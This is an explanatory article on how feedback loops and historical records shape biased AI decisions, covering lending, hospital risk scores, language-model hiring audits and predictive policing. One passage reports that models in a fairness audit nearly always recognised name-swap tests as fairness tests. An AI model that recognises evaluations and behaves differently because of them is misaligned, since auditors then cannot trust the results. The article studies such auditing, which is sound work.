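# Learning from user feedback and records of inequality: how AI systems adapt, and how feedback loops distort what they learn

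## How AI systems learn from reactions and records, and what a feedback loop is

Developers periodically update many artificial intelligence (AI) systems after release, using new data gathered while people use them. Two kinds of data matter most here. User feedback consists of signals from the people who use a system, and historical records are stored data on past decisions and outcomes, such as loans, arrests, hires or medical spending. Both can improve a system, but they can also distort what it learns, because some users react far more than others and records reflect the inequalities of their time. A system in use also helps determine the next batch of data. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs affect the data or the people that determine its later outputs.

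When a user presses the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply, they give explicit feedback, because they mean it as a judgement. The company can also log implicit feedback, such as whether the user wrote another message or came back the next day. Both kinds are imperfect measures of quality. People click the first search result partly because it is first. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of one production chatbot often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying reply and reacted only to the final, concrete answer.

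A lender's archive is one example of historical records. Each entry holds what the lender knew about an applicant, whether it approved the loan and, if it did, whether the borrower paid the money back. The lender made these entries in the course of business, not to train an AI system, and they reflect its past habits as well as the borrowers' finances.

### From a loan file to a decision

A feature is an input to a model, such as a loan applicant's income, existing debts, or years in their current job. A label is the answer the model learns to predict, such as whether the borrower repaid. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels in the lender's archive. A lender can observe repayment directly. When developers have no direct record of what they want to predict, they often settle for a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it,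 as medical cost might stand in for illness.

Given the features of a new applicant, the trained model returns a prediction, such as a 0.86 probability of repayment. The decision comes from comparing that prediction with a threshold, which someone has to choose. This applicant gets the loan if the threshold is 0.80 but not if it is 0.90. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* emphasizes that a human picks this value and that training does not produce it. The model and threshold together form the lender's policy, the rule a system uses to turn what it observes into an action. A chatbot also has a policy, but its action is a reply instead of a yes or no.

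Retraining means fitting the model again, or updating it, on data gathered since the last version. Some organisations do this once a year, others more or less continuously.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Much confusion in this field arises because "bias" has several meanings. To a statistician, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average. If a model predicts that 90 percent of a set of applicants will repay and only 85 percent do, it has a bias of five percentage points. This meaning need not involve social groups. In ordinary speech, bias more often means unequal treatment, as when a lender accepts a man and rejects a woman whose file is otherwise identical. Other writers use it to mean an unequal outcome, such as a lender approving 70 percent of applicants from one group and 50 percent from another, whatever the reason. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann,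 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Zurich, calls unequal treatment "disparate treatment" and unequal outcomes "disparate impact".

A system can easily be biased in one of these senses and not in another. Suppose that one group has lower incomes than another, and that income predicts repayment. A model with no statistical error and a single threshold for everybody treats identical files identically, but still approves the poorer group less often. Equalising the approval rates would mean using a lower threshold for that group, and then two people with identical files could get different decisions. So we learn little from the claim that a system "is biased" until the speaker says which meaning they intend.

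Disparity, a more neutral word, means a measured difference between groups in treatment, error rate or outcome, whatever its cause. Historical bias is a narrower term for an inequality between groups that past unfair treatment has produced in people's real circumstances, so even complete and accurate records contain it. For example, if employers kept a group out of well-paid jobs, its members have lower incomes, and a loan file that states those incomes correctly still reflects that exclusion.

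### The decision pipeline

Identifying exactly where a feedback loop acts requires a map of the system. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) drew one in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, using dynamical systems theory, the branch of applied mathematics that studies how systems change over time. They represent the system as a chain of blocks, each a function that turns one quantity into the next.

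1. A person *i* comes out of the population *I* and before the system, through a sampling function *s*: *I* → *i*. For a lender, this is whoever applies.
2. That person has true characteristics θ (theta) that bear on the decision, *g*: *i* → θ. Here θ is the applicant's real capacity to pay back a loan, which nobody sees directly.
3. Measurement turns θ into observed features *x*, such as a credit score, and a sensitive attribute *a*, such as race or gender: *r*: θ → *x*, *a*. Developers may or may not include *a* among the inputs to the model.
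4. The characteristics also give rise to an outcome *y*, repayment or default, *t*: θ → *y*. It becomes known only later.
5. A model *f*: *x* → *ŷ* predicts the outcome from the features. It comes from a dataset (*X*, *Y*) of earlier feature–label pairs.
6. A decision rule *h*: *ŷ* → *d* turns the prediction into a decision. In the simplest case *d* = 1, meaning approval, whenever *ŷ* reaches the threshold.

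The features and the outcome are both imperfect stand-ins for θ, so even this bare chain has several places where error can get in.

The chain is an open loop if the decision changes nothing earlier in it. The loop is closed when the decision alters one of the earlier blocks, so that the system's output becomes part of its later input. Retraining alone does not close the loop. Google's *生产型机器学习系统*, a course page on machine learning systems in production, gives the example of a model that detects whether a person in a photo is smiling. The developers regularly retrain it on a database of stock photography that updates every month, but its predictions have no effect on which photos enter the database, so there is no feedback loop. A lender that retrains on the loans it chose to grant does have a feedback loop, because its past decisions determine which loans are in the training data.

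Definitions of a feedback loop vary in breadth. Google's definition covers cases where a model's predictions influence the training data for the same model or another one. For example, a film recommender affects what people watch, and their viewing then shapes later recommenders. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds a less obvious route, in which people hired to label training data hand the work to other AI models. The pipeline also allows for a broader kind of loop, in which a decision changes people or their records while the model stays the same.

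### Five places where the decision can come back

Pagan and colleagues name each loop after the block that the decision changes. They leave out the prediction step, which only applies a finished model to a new case.

In a sampling loop, a system's decisions affect who appears in its later data. Voice assistants have worked less well for non-native speakers than for native ones. If non-native speakers give up on the product, the developer receives recordings mainly from native speakers, and the retrained model may work even worse for non-native speakers. The developer may not notice, because the dissatisfied users are no longer in the data.

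In an individual loop, the system's output changes θ, the attributes of the person using it. A recommender that keeps showing a reader articles from one side of a political question may shift the reader's opinion, so that its next recommendation goes to someone with somewhat different views.

A feature loop changes the observed features, whether or not anything underlying them has changed. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and the next lender sees the new score. An applicant who never got a loan had no chance to change their score this way.

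The "ML model feedback loop", or model loop, works through the training data. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, so the staff records used to retrain a hiring model leave out good candidates the model rejected. Police patrols produce data in a similar way.

In an outcome loop, a decision changes the outcome that someone later records. For example, a lender might approve an applicant with a high predicted risk but charge a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the payments harder to meet, the borrower defaults, and the lender records the default as though it confirmed the prediction. This process becomes a loop only when someone uses the recorded outcome again, such as in retraining.

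Individual and feature loops are easy to confuse in practice, particularly when people respond on purpose. A student who studies harder to meet a college's published admission rule changes θ, while one who only drills for the entrance test may change only *x*. Pagan and colleagues call such deliberate responses "adversarial" loops. Baumann, who reprints the later conference version of their paper, includes a note that the word implies no malice, only that the person and the decision-maker want different things. Many of the papers Pagan and colleagues reviewed assume that effort improves a person's qualifications, when it may change only their recorded features.

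A single lending decision sets off all five loops at once, and each loop affects the data in its own way. Representation bias means that a dataset contains too few people from some group, or an unrepresentative selection of them. Measurement bias means that the recorded features or outcomes match the true characteristics less closely for some groups than for others.

| Loop | What a loan decision can change | Bias it can affect |
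|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies in the next round | Representation bias |
| Individual | The applicant's actual creditworthiness | Historical bias |
| Feature | The applicant's credit score | Measurement bias |
| Model | Which loans enter the training data | Representation bias |
| Outcome | Whether the borrower repays | Measurement bias |

The scheme is useful because it shows what a remedy will miss. A lender that stops retraining its model ends the model loop, but its refusals can still discourage applicants and its loans still change credit scores. Lending to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model would have rejected supplies missing training data, but it does not address defaults that a high interest rate helped to cause.

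The classification is conceptual and does not measure how strong any of these loops is in a working system. Pagan and colleagues tested it by sorting existing research into it, 24 papers at first and 27 in the conference version. Feature loops appeared most often, while sampling and outcome loops had three papers each. They claim completeness only for the cases they found, and they note that some blocks could be split further. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, uses the same five types and lists adversarial loops alongside them.

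### Gaps that grow, hold or shrink

Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can reduce bias as well as perpetuate or reinforce it. In their simulation of a recommender system, one loop removed a measurement bias that was present at the start.

Suppose a lender's approval rates for two groups differ by 10 percentage points, and each round of decisions and retraining multiplies the gap by a fixed number *k*. After *n* rounds, the gap is 10 × *k*ⁿ percentage points.

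| Rounds | *k* = 1.1 | *k* = 1.0 | *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 67.3 | 10.0 | 1.2 |

The loop amplifies the gap when *k* is 1.1, preserves it at 1.0, and shrinks it at 0.9. After one round the three lenders are within two points of each other, and an auditor with noisy data could hardly tell them apart, but after twenty rounds they differ widely.

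Engineers call an amplifying loop "positive" and a stabilising one "negative". This can cause confusion because other writers call any loop with bad results "negative". For example, Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that uses "negative" for a loop in which former prisoners' poor access to finance increases reoffending, although engineers would call that loop positive.

No real system keeps a constant *k* forever. With *k* at 1.1, the gap would pass 100 points in the 25th round, which is impossible, so growth has to level off, and an amplifying loop may end in a large but steady gap. A correcting loop can also be unstable. If the lender reacts to each gap with a correction 2.1 times its size, a gap of 10 points becomes one of 11 in the other group's favour, then 12.1 back the other way, and so on in widening swings. Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether a system settles, and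 whether the state it settles in is desirable. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems (2026)* similarly concludes from research on recommenders that their loops, left alone, can end in highly unequal steady states, but that designers who treat fairness as a long-term objective can steer them towards better ones.

A steady gap can also be hard to interpret, because different kinds of loop can produce it. Suppose *k* is 0.9 in the shrinking loop and new inequality from outside the system adds one point per round. A gap of 10 points then stays at 10, since 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, and on a chart it looks the same as a 10-point gap in a preserving loop that receives no new inequality. If someone closes the gap by hand, it stays closed in the preserving loop but grows back to 6.5 points within ten rounds in the shrinking loop.

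## What a model inherits from records of unequal treatment

The lenders in those examples all started with a gap of 10 percentage points. A gap like that can exist before any feedback loop begins, because the first version of a model learns only from past records. Past inequality can affect the model in three ways. Developers may train it on a label that means different things for different groups, or on decisions that people made unfairly. The records may also contain less useful information about one group, which makes predictions for that group less accurate even when every entry is correct.

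### Medical spending in place of illness

The best-known case of a biased proxy label comes from American hospitals. Many health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, with access to its inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients.

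The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to produce a risk score for the following year. It did not use race as an input. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme for them. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 with the patients' actual health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

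Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26 percent more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

The label caused this gap. The software predicted total medical spending accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill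 Black patients were.

This is a clear case of historical bias, since the spending records were accurate. Two routine checks would have missed it. The first tests whether the model predicts its label equally well for both groups, and it did. The second compares the groups' shares of the places. Black patients were about 12 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those above the 97th percentile, so they looked over-represented. But they were also much sicker on average, and should have had far more of the places based on illness.

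Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many more Black patients would be selected if the bias were removed. They repeatedly replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The swaps relied on illness counts that a working model would have to predict, so 46.5 percent is a benchmark for the size of the bias, not a result that any replacement software achieved.

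In a separate experiment, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's own data, again without race, and changed only the quantity to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total spending, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all spending, compared with 16.5 percent for the spending model's group.

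Doctors had the final say over most enrolments, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 percent.

A biased label also changes which inputs are worth including. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this effect in the same case. Suppose a developer adds each patient's distance from the nearest clinic. People who live far away may spend less without being any healthier, so this input could improve the forecast of spending but worsen the ranking by need.

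### Past decisions as labels

Sometimes the label records a decision about a person and doesn't directly measure how that person turned out. For example, an employer might train a screening model on records of which past applicants its recruiters invited to interview. If the recruiters invited 60 percent of men and 40 percent of equally qualified women, a model that predicts invitations accurately will give women lower scores. Improving the model's accuracy would only make it reproduce the recruiters' decisions more closely. Removing gender from the inputs helps only to the extent that the other inputs don't reveal it.

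Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved more generally that a model trained with a decision-maker's past decisions as labels becomes less favourable to a group the more the decision-maker discriminates against that group. They cite several papers that describe such labels as common in hiring software.

The same thing can happen less visibly when developers fill in missing outcomes with zeros. Suppose a hospital wants to predict a disease and counts every untested patient as healthy. If its doctors test one group less often, that group's recorded disease rate falls, and the model learns that people in the group need less attention. Rambachan and Roth note that some medical applications do fill in missing outcomes this way. Their proofs and simulation show the direction of the effect, but not its size in any hospital or company.

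### Thin credit files

A model trained on the right label and accurate records can still serve one group worse if it has less information about that group. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) used credit reports on 50 million people to test how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted which American mortgage applicants would fall seriously behind on debts. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to observe, so the study looked at their credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans instead.

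They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who kept up with payments had a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. AUC ranges from 0.5 for random ranking to 1 for perfect ranking. It was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson built their own models, ranging from a simple regression to machine learning on 219 variables, to test whether the scoring formula was less accurate for the minority because most of the people in the training data belong to the majority. Fitting a separate model for each group hardly changed the difference in accuracy, and neither did giving the groups equal weight in training. The same variables mattered for both groups and worked in much the same way.

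Differences in credit files explained much more of the accuracy gap. For people with only one or two accounts on file, the score had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14 accounts, and minority applicants were roughly twice as likely to have such thin files. They were also more likely to have a past default or no mortgage on record, both of which make the score less informative. When Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types of file, the mix of types accounted for 46 to 53 percent of the gap. Most of the remainder came from people who had never defaulted. Adding payday loan records did not reduce it, and the researchers suspect that less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

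It may not be obvious why noise should lead to more refusals, since errors can go in either direction. The reason is that a sensible lender discounts an unreliable score and leans more on what it knows about similar applicants. In the model that Blattner and Nelson used, if the lender had only one score to go on, its estimate of an applicant would be

estimate = *w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average, where *w* = *h* / (*h* + *h*₀).

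Here *h* is the precision of the score (one divided by the variance of its noise), and *h*₀ is one divided by the variance of true creditworthiness within the group. Suppose the group average is 70, the lender requires an estimate of 80, and an applicant scores 90. With a precise score and *w* at 0.75, the estimate is 85 and the applicant gets the loan. With a noisy score and *w* at 0.25, the estimate is 75 and the lender refuses. Noise therefore hurts strong applicants from groups with low averages and helps weak applicants from groups with high averages.

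Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. Lenders approved about 35 percent of minority applicants and more than 50 percent of the others. When the researchers simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for both groups, the minority approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. (The 46 to 53 percent mentioned earlier is a share of the accuracy gap.) Almost half of the increase came from fewer refusals of people whose true risk was acceptable.

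Low-income applicants gained only 0.8 points, partly because better scores also revealed risky borrowers whom lenders had been approving. That estimate is less certain because it relies on a weaker statistical instrument. Both results come from a model in which lenders are perfectly competitive and people's real risk of default is fixed. They therefore measure the effect of noise, but not of inequalities, such as discrimination at work, that make some groups more likely to default.

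### When a model reverses past discrimination

Rambachan and Roth showed that a model can either inherit the discrimination in its records or reverse it, depending on how people came to be in the data and what the model predicts.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of loan applicants, A and B, are equal in size and have identical files. Loan officers meet every applicant. Half of each group make a good impression, and 90 percent of them would repay; the other half make a poor impression, and 60 percent of them would repay. The overall repayment rate would therefore be 75 percent in both groups. The officers judge these chances correctly but never write down their impressions. They lend to applicants in A who have at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, but require at least 80 percent for B. So they approve everyone in A but only the half of B who made a good impression.

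A developer who now trains a model on the bank's records has three options, and each gives a different result.

| What the model predicts | Records used | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Approved applicants only | 75% | 90% |
| Approval | All applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Repayment, counting refusals as failures | All applicants | 75% | 45% |

With the first option, the model rates group B above group A, although the two are equally creditworthy. The officers held group B to a high standard, so the archive includes only its best applicants, and the model has no data on why they did so well. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". With either of the other options, the model inherits the discrimination.

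Reversal requires several conditions to hold together:

- The model learns from real outcomes, and only from people whom the decision-makers selected.
- The decision-makers discriminate by holding one group to a different standard.
- They also act on useful information that the data leave out.
- The records measure the outcome equally well for both groups.
- The model can tell the groups apart, either directly or through other features.

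If the last condition fails in the loan example, the model pools the two groups and predicts 80 percent for both. Rambachan and Roth find that the effect can go in either direction when the features only partly reveal group membership. The hospital software failed the outcome condition because a dollar of spending represented less illness in one group than in the other.

The reversal claim is only that worse discrimination in the past makes the model's predictions for the group more favourable than they would otherwise have been. The model can still treat the group badly overall. The favourable predictions are also wrong, so a bank that believed the 90 percent figure would see more defaults in group B than it expected. If the officers had instead set a lower bar for group B to help it, the model would have learned to rate the group lower.

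Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on police searches in New York City from 2008 to 2013. A biased officer searches members of the targeted group on weaker grounds, so more of the searches find nothing and the group looks less risky in the data. They deleted some of the real searches using a rule whose bias they could adjust. Depending on the bias, Black people made up 80 to 95 percent of the searches that remained. As the bias increased, a model trained to predict contraband among the people searched placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, but models trained to predict the search itself, or to treat people who weren't searched as if a search had found nothing, placed more of them there. The simulation added artificial bias to searches that real officers had already selected, and assumed the officers' reports of contraband were accurate, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't show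 which effect would be stronger in a police department's own records.

Mortgage data offer a hint about how often the conditions hold. If lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, minority borrowers who only just got a loan should have defaulted less often than other borrowers who only just got one. Blattner and Nelson estimated roughly equal default rates for the two groups, 6.9 percent for minority borrowers and 6.3 percent for the others. These figures cover refinancing loans in lower-income areas and do not rule out discrimination elsewhere. In that market, though, reversal would have had little effect, while thin credit files were causing measurable harm.

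### Language models as recruiters and lenders

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from a vast body of text in which old inequalities appear in many forms. It does not usually learn to hire or lend from one company's records. Its developers then train it further to behave as they want, so whether it reproduces recorded disparities has to be tested case by case.

Researchers usually test language models for hiring bias as they test human employers, by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for a name suggesting a race or gender and comparing the responses. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 such pairs each, modelled on an experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. The gap among human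 employers was similar, at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation, or 2.1 points as reported by Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training changed the pattern, although GPT-3.5 was the only earlier model they tested.

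Vohra and Ravikiran ran the most careful recent test, reported in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fixed their main test before collecting data. For each of three tasks (hiring, lending and medical triage), they paired 12 profiles with 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The models shortlisted 56 percent of applicants overall, and the callback gap was 0.2 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. They rated applicants with Black-sounding names 0.047 points higher, but this difference was not significant after the correction.

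A test may find no difference because it isn't sensitive enough to detect one, so Vohra and Ravikiran checked theirs by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 ranking positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. After adding more hiring data, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black-sounding names larger than 0.052 positions. Their lending and triage tests were less sensitive and could have missed penalties of up to 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively. For comparison, being listed first improved a candidate's hiring rank by 0.11 positions.

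Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in simpler audits. When four candidates differed only in their names, the models always ranked them equally and, when asked, nearly always identified the exercise as a fairness test. The study's ranking results therefore come from candidates of varying quality, which made the test harder to recognize.

But names are a weak signal, and other cues have produced much larger gaps. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and made a second version of each, keeping the applicant's finances but changing the neighbourhood details to describe a mostly White area with a similar income level. Three of the four small open models they tested refused the original version significantly more often. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 percent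 of applications from majority-Hispanic areas in New York and 34.0 percent of the second versions. The same model had shown the strongest preference for Black-sounding names in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, so a model's result on one task with one cue is a poor guide to its results on others. The paired neighbourhoods also differed slightly in relative income, which may explain a little of the gap.

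Results also vary with the question. The later models in the study by Gao and colleagues mostly favoured women for interviews. Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1 to 3 percent on average. Part of that gap came from descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which the researchers had added to match stereotypes. In medicine, *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 36,000 descriptions of patients and found that two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, often repeated racial and gender stereotypes about who has which disease. This is more direct evidence of what the models associate with a group than of how they would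 treat a patient.

A large gap in a model's decisions may not be copied from the records, even when it runs in the same direction. The gap in the mortgage results could be inherited, since American lenders refused 16.6 percent of Black applicants for standard home-purchase loans in 2023 and 5.8 percent of non-Hispanic White applicants. But when Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons in the models' output for each refusal with those the real lender had recorded, the two matched poorly. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood's racial make-up did not reliably help, and some anti-bias instructions widened the gap.

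## Predictive policing: data that follow the patrols

The hospital, credit and hiring records described above existed before any model learned from them. In predictive policing, the model's output affects later records. Software forecasts where crime will happen, the police department sends patrols there, and the officers log the crimes they come across. Those entries help produce the next forecast, which makes this a model loop in the classification by Pagan and colleagues.

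Most research on these loops concerns software that ranks places and not people, especially a product called PredPol. PredPol's inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes. Its algorithm adapts a model of earthquakes, in which each shock makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while. The forecast crime rate in area *r* at time *t* is

λ_r(*t*) = μ_r + Σ *m*ω e^(−ω(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over past crimes in the area, at times *t*ᵢ. Here μ_r is the area's background rate, *m* is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the extra risk fades. Every crime that someone logs therefore raises the forecast for its own area.

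*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. Only discovered incidents depend directly on where the software sent the patrols. They are usually the minority. Victims and witnesses account for about 80 percent of the crimes that come to police attention and officers at the scene for about 6 percent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). The mix varies by offence, because burglary victims often call the police and people who buy drugs rarely do.

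### Two districts and one officer

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with a simple model. A police force has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains one red ball for each past incident in A and one black ball for each past incident in B. Every day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour; otherwise it stays the same. The proportion of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

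The goal is to give each district a share of patrols equal to its share of crime. The model makes the favorable assumption that police are equally suspicious in both districts. In a district with a crime rate of 10 percent, an officer discovers a crime on 10 percent of visits, on average.

Suppose first that the crime rates are equal, but the archive contains 60 incidents from A and 40 from B, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more. A now gets 60 percent of the patrols, so on average 60 percent of new discoveries come from A, and its expected share of the archive stays at 60 percent. In any single run, the share moves up or down by chance. It moves most early on, when the urn holds few incidents, and eventually settles.

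Ensign and colleagues use a known result about such urns to show that the final share is a random draw from a Beta distribution set by the starting counts, in this case Beta(60, 40). Its density at *x* is proportional to *x*⁵⁹(1 − *x*)³⁹, its mean is 0.60, and its standard deviation is

√(60 × 40 / (100² × 101)) ≈ 0.05.

So A's long-run share of patrols will probably be between 50 and 70 percent, with only about a 2 percent chance of ending below the correct figure of 50 percent. More years of patrols do not correct this, because they produce data in the same proportions as the patrols. On average this loop preserves the gap, as in the earlier example with *k* = 1.0. The outcome varies more with a smaller archive. With 6 and 4 past incidents, the mean is still 0.60, but the standard deviation is about 0.15, and B has a one in four chance of ending up with more patrols than A.

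The result changes if crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose A has a crime rate of 10 percent, B has a rate of 11 percent, and each starts with 50 balls. On the first day, the urn gains an average of 0.050 balls for A and 0.055 for B. As B's share of the urn rises, B gets more patrols, which discover more crime there. At every stage, the expected ratio of new B balls to new A balls is 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn, so the imbalance keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols with probability 1, although a share proportional to its crime rate would be only 52.4 percent.

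But this can take a very long time. If the urn follows its average path, B will not have two-thirds of the patrols until the urn holds about 150,000 balls, which would take this one officer some 4,000 years. Over a realistic period, the starting counts would matter much more than the one-point difference in crime. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more, or when old incidents drop out of the data, as they do in PredPol.

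Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing every round. The two areas with the most police records started with 609 and 379 balls, and their estimated rates of drug crime were 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Assigning patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7 percent of officers to the first area. In the simulation, the first area's share of patrols approached 100 percent within 1,000 days.

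### Adding residents' reports

Most real systems also use reported incidents. Residents of both districts can call the police wherever the officer is that day, so reports keep adding balls for the less patrolled district, and it never loses all its patrols. The more patrolled district still has an advantage because officers discover more incidents there, which count in addition to its residents' reports.

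Ensign and colleagues derive an equation for the result. A's long-run share of patrols, *x*, is the solution between 0 and 1 of

Δ*x*² − (Δ + *R*)*x* + *w*ᵣ*r*_A = 0,

where *r*_A is A's rate of reported incidents and *w*ᵣ is the weight on reports. *R* is the two districts' combined rate of reported incidents, multiplied by that weight, and Δ is B's discovery rate minus A's, multiplied by the weight on discoveries. The table applies the equation to two examples, giving discoveries and reports equal weight and assuming that both match the true crime rates.

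| Crime rates in A and B | B's share of crime | B's patrols, using discoveries only | B's patrols, using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 30% | 75.0% | 100% | 82.3% |

The reports remove nearly all of the error when the districts have similar crime rates, but B still gets seven percentage points too many patrols when the rates are very different. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is a problem for the police, because forecasts are most useful when districts differ.

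### Correcting for where the patrols went

Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to crimes discovered where patrols were more likely to be. After each discovery, the system draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the second ball is a different colour from the first. If A gets 90 percent of the patrols, the system keeps one in ten of the discoveries from A and nine in ten of those from B.

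Suppose the crime rate is 10 percent in both districts. A then adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 balls a day on average, and B adds the same amount, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, although A has nine times as many patrols. If A's share of the patrols is *x*, the districts add *x*(1 − *x*)λ_A and *x*(1 − *x*)λ_B balls, where λ_A and λ_B are their true crime rates. The ratio between these amounts is the true ratio of crime, however the patrols are divided. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give extra weight to people they were unlikely to sample. If the data also include reports, the correction filters only the discoveries and gives full weight to reports from the district the officer did not visit.

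A police department could apply this filter to its own data without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter with PredPol's published algorithm. They trained the algorithm on the previous 180 days of Oakland data and ran each simulated year 300 times. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely and did not settle on the true ratio of crime, even when the data included many reported incidents. With the filter, they centred on roughly the right ratio but were still noisy.

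The correction works only if chance plays some part in where patrols go and the department knows the probabilities. PredPol normally sends officers to the areas at the top of its ranking, and an area that never gets a patrol has no discoveries to adjust. The records must also show which incidents officers discovered and which ones residents reported. Most importantly, officers must be equally likely to notice and log a crime in every district, and residents' reports must match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discovery and reporting rates do not track actual crime.

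Their model also leaves out deterrence, which is the main reason police send patrols to high-crime areas. If patrols prevented enough crime, a heavily patrolled district might produce fewer discoveries, which would weaken the loop.

### Simulations in Oakland and Baltimore

The Oakland data came from an earlier study by Lum and Isaac (2016), *To Predict and Serve?*, which brought the problem to wide attention. They chose drug crime partly because health surveys can estimate it without police data. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population matching Oakland's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in parts of West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere. Most residents of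 those areas were non-white and had low incomes.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police data for every day of 2011. It would have subjected Black people to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of White people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups. This part of the study included no feedback, so the algorithm only reproduced the pattern in past police records.

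To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data used for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and other areas then grew larger than it had without the extra crimes. This suggests that feedback widens the gap, but how quickly it does so depends on the assumed 20 percent.

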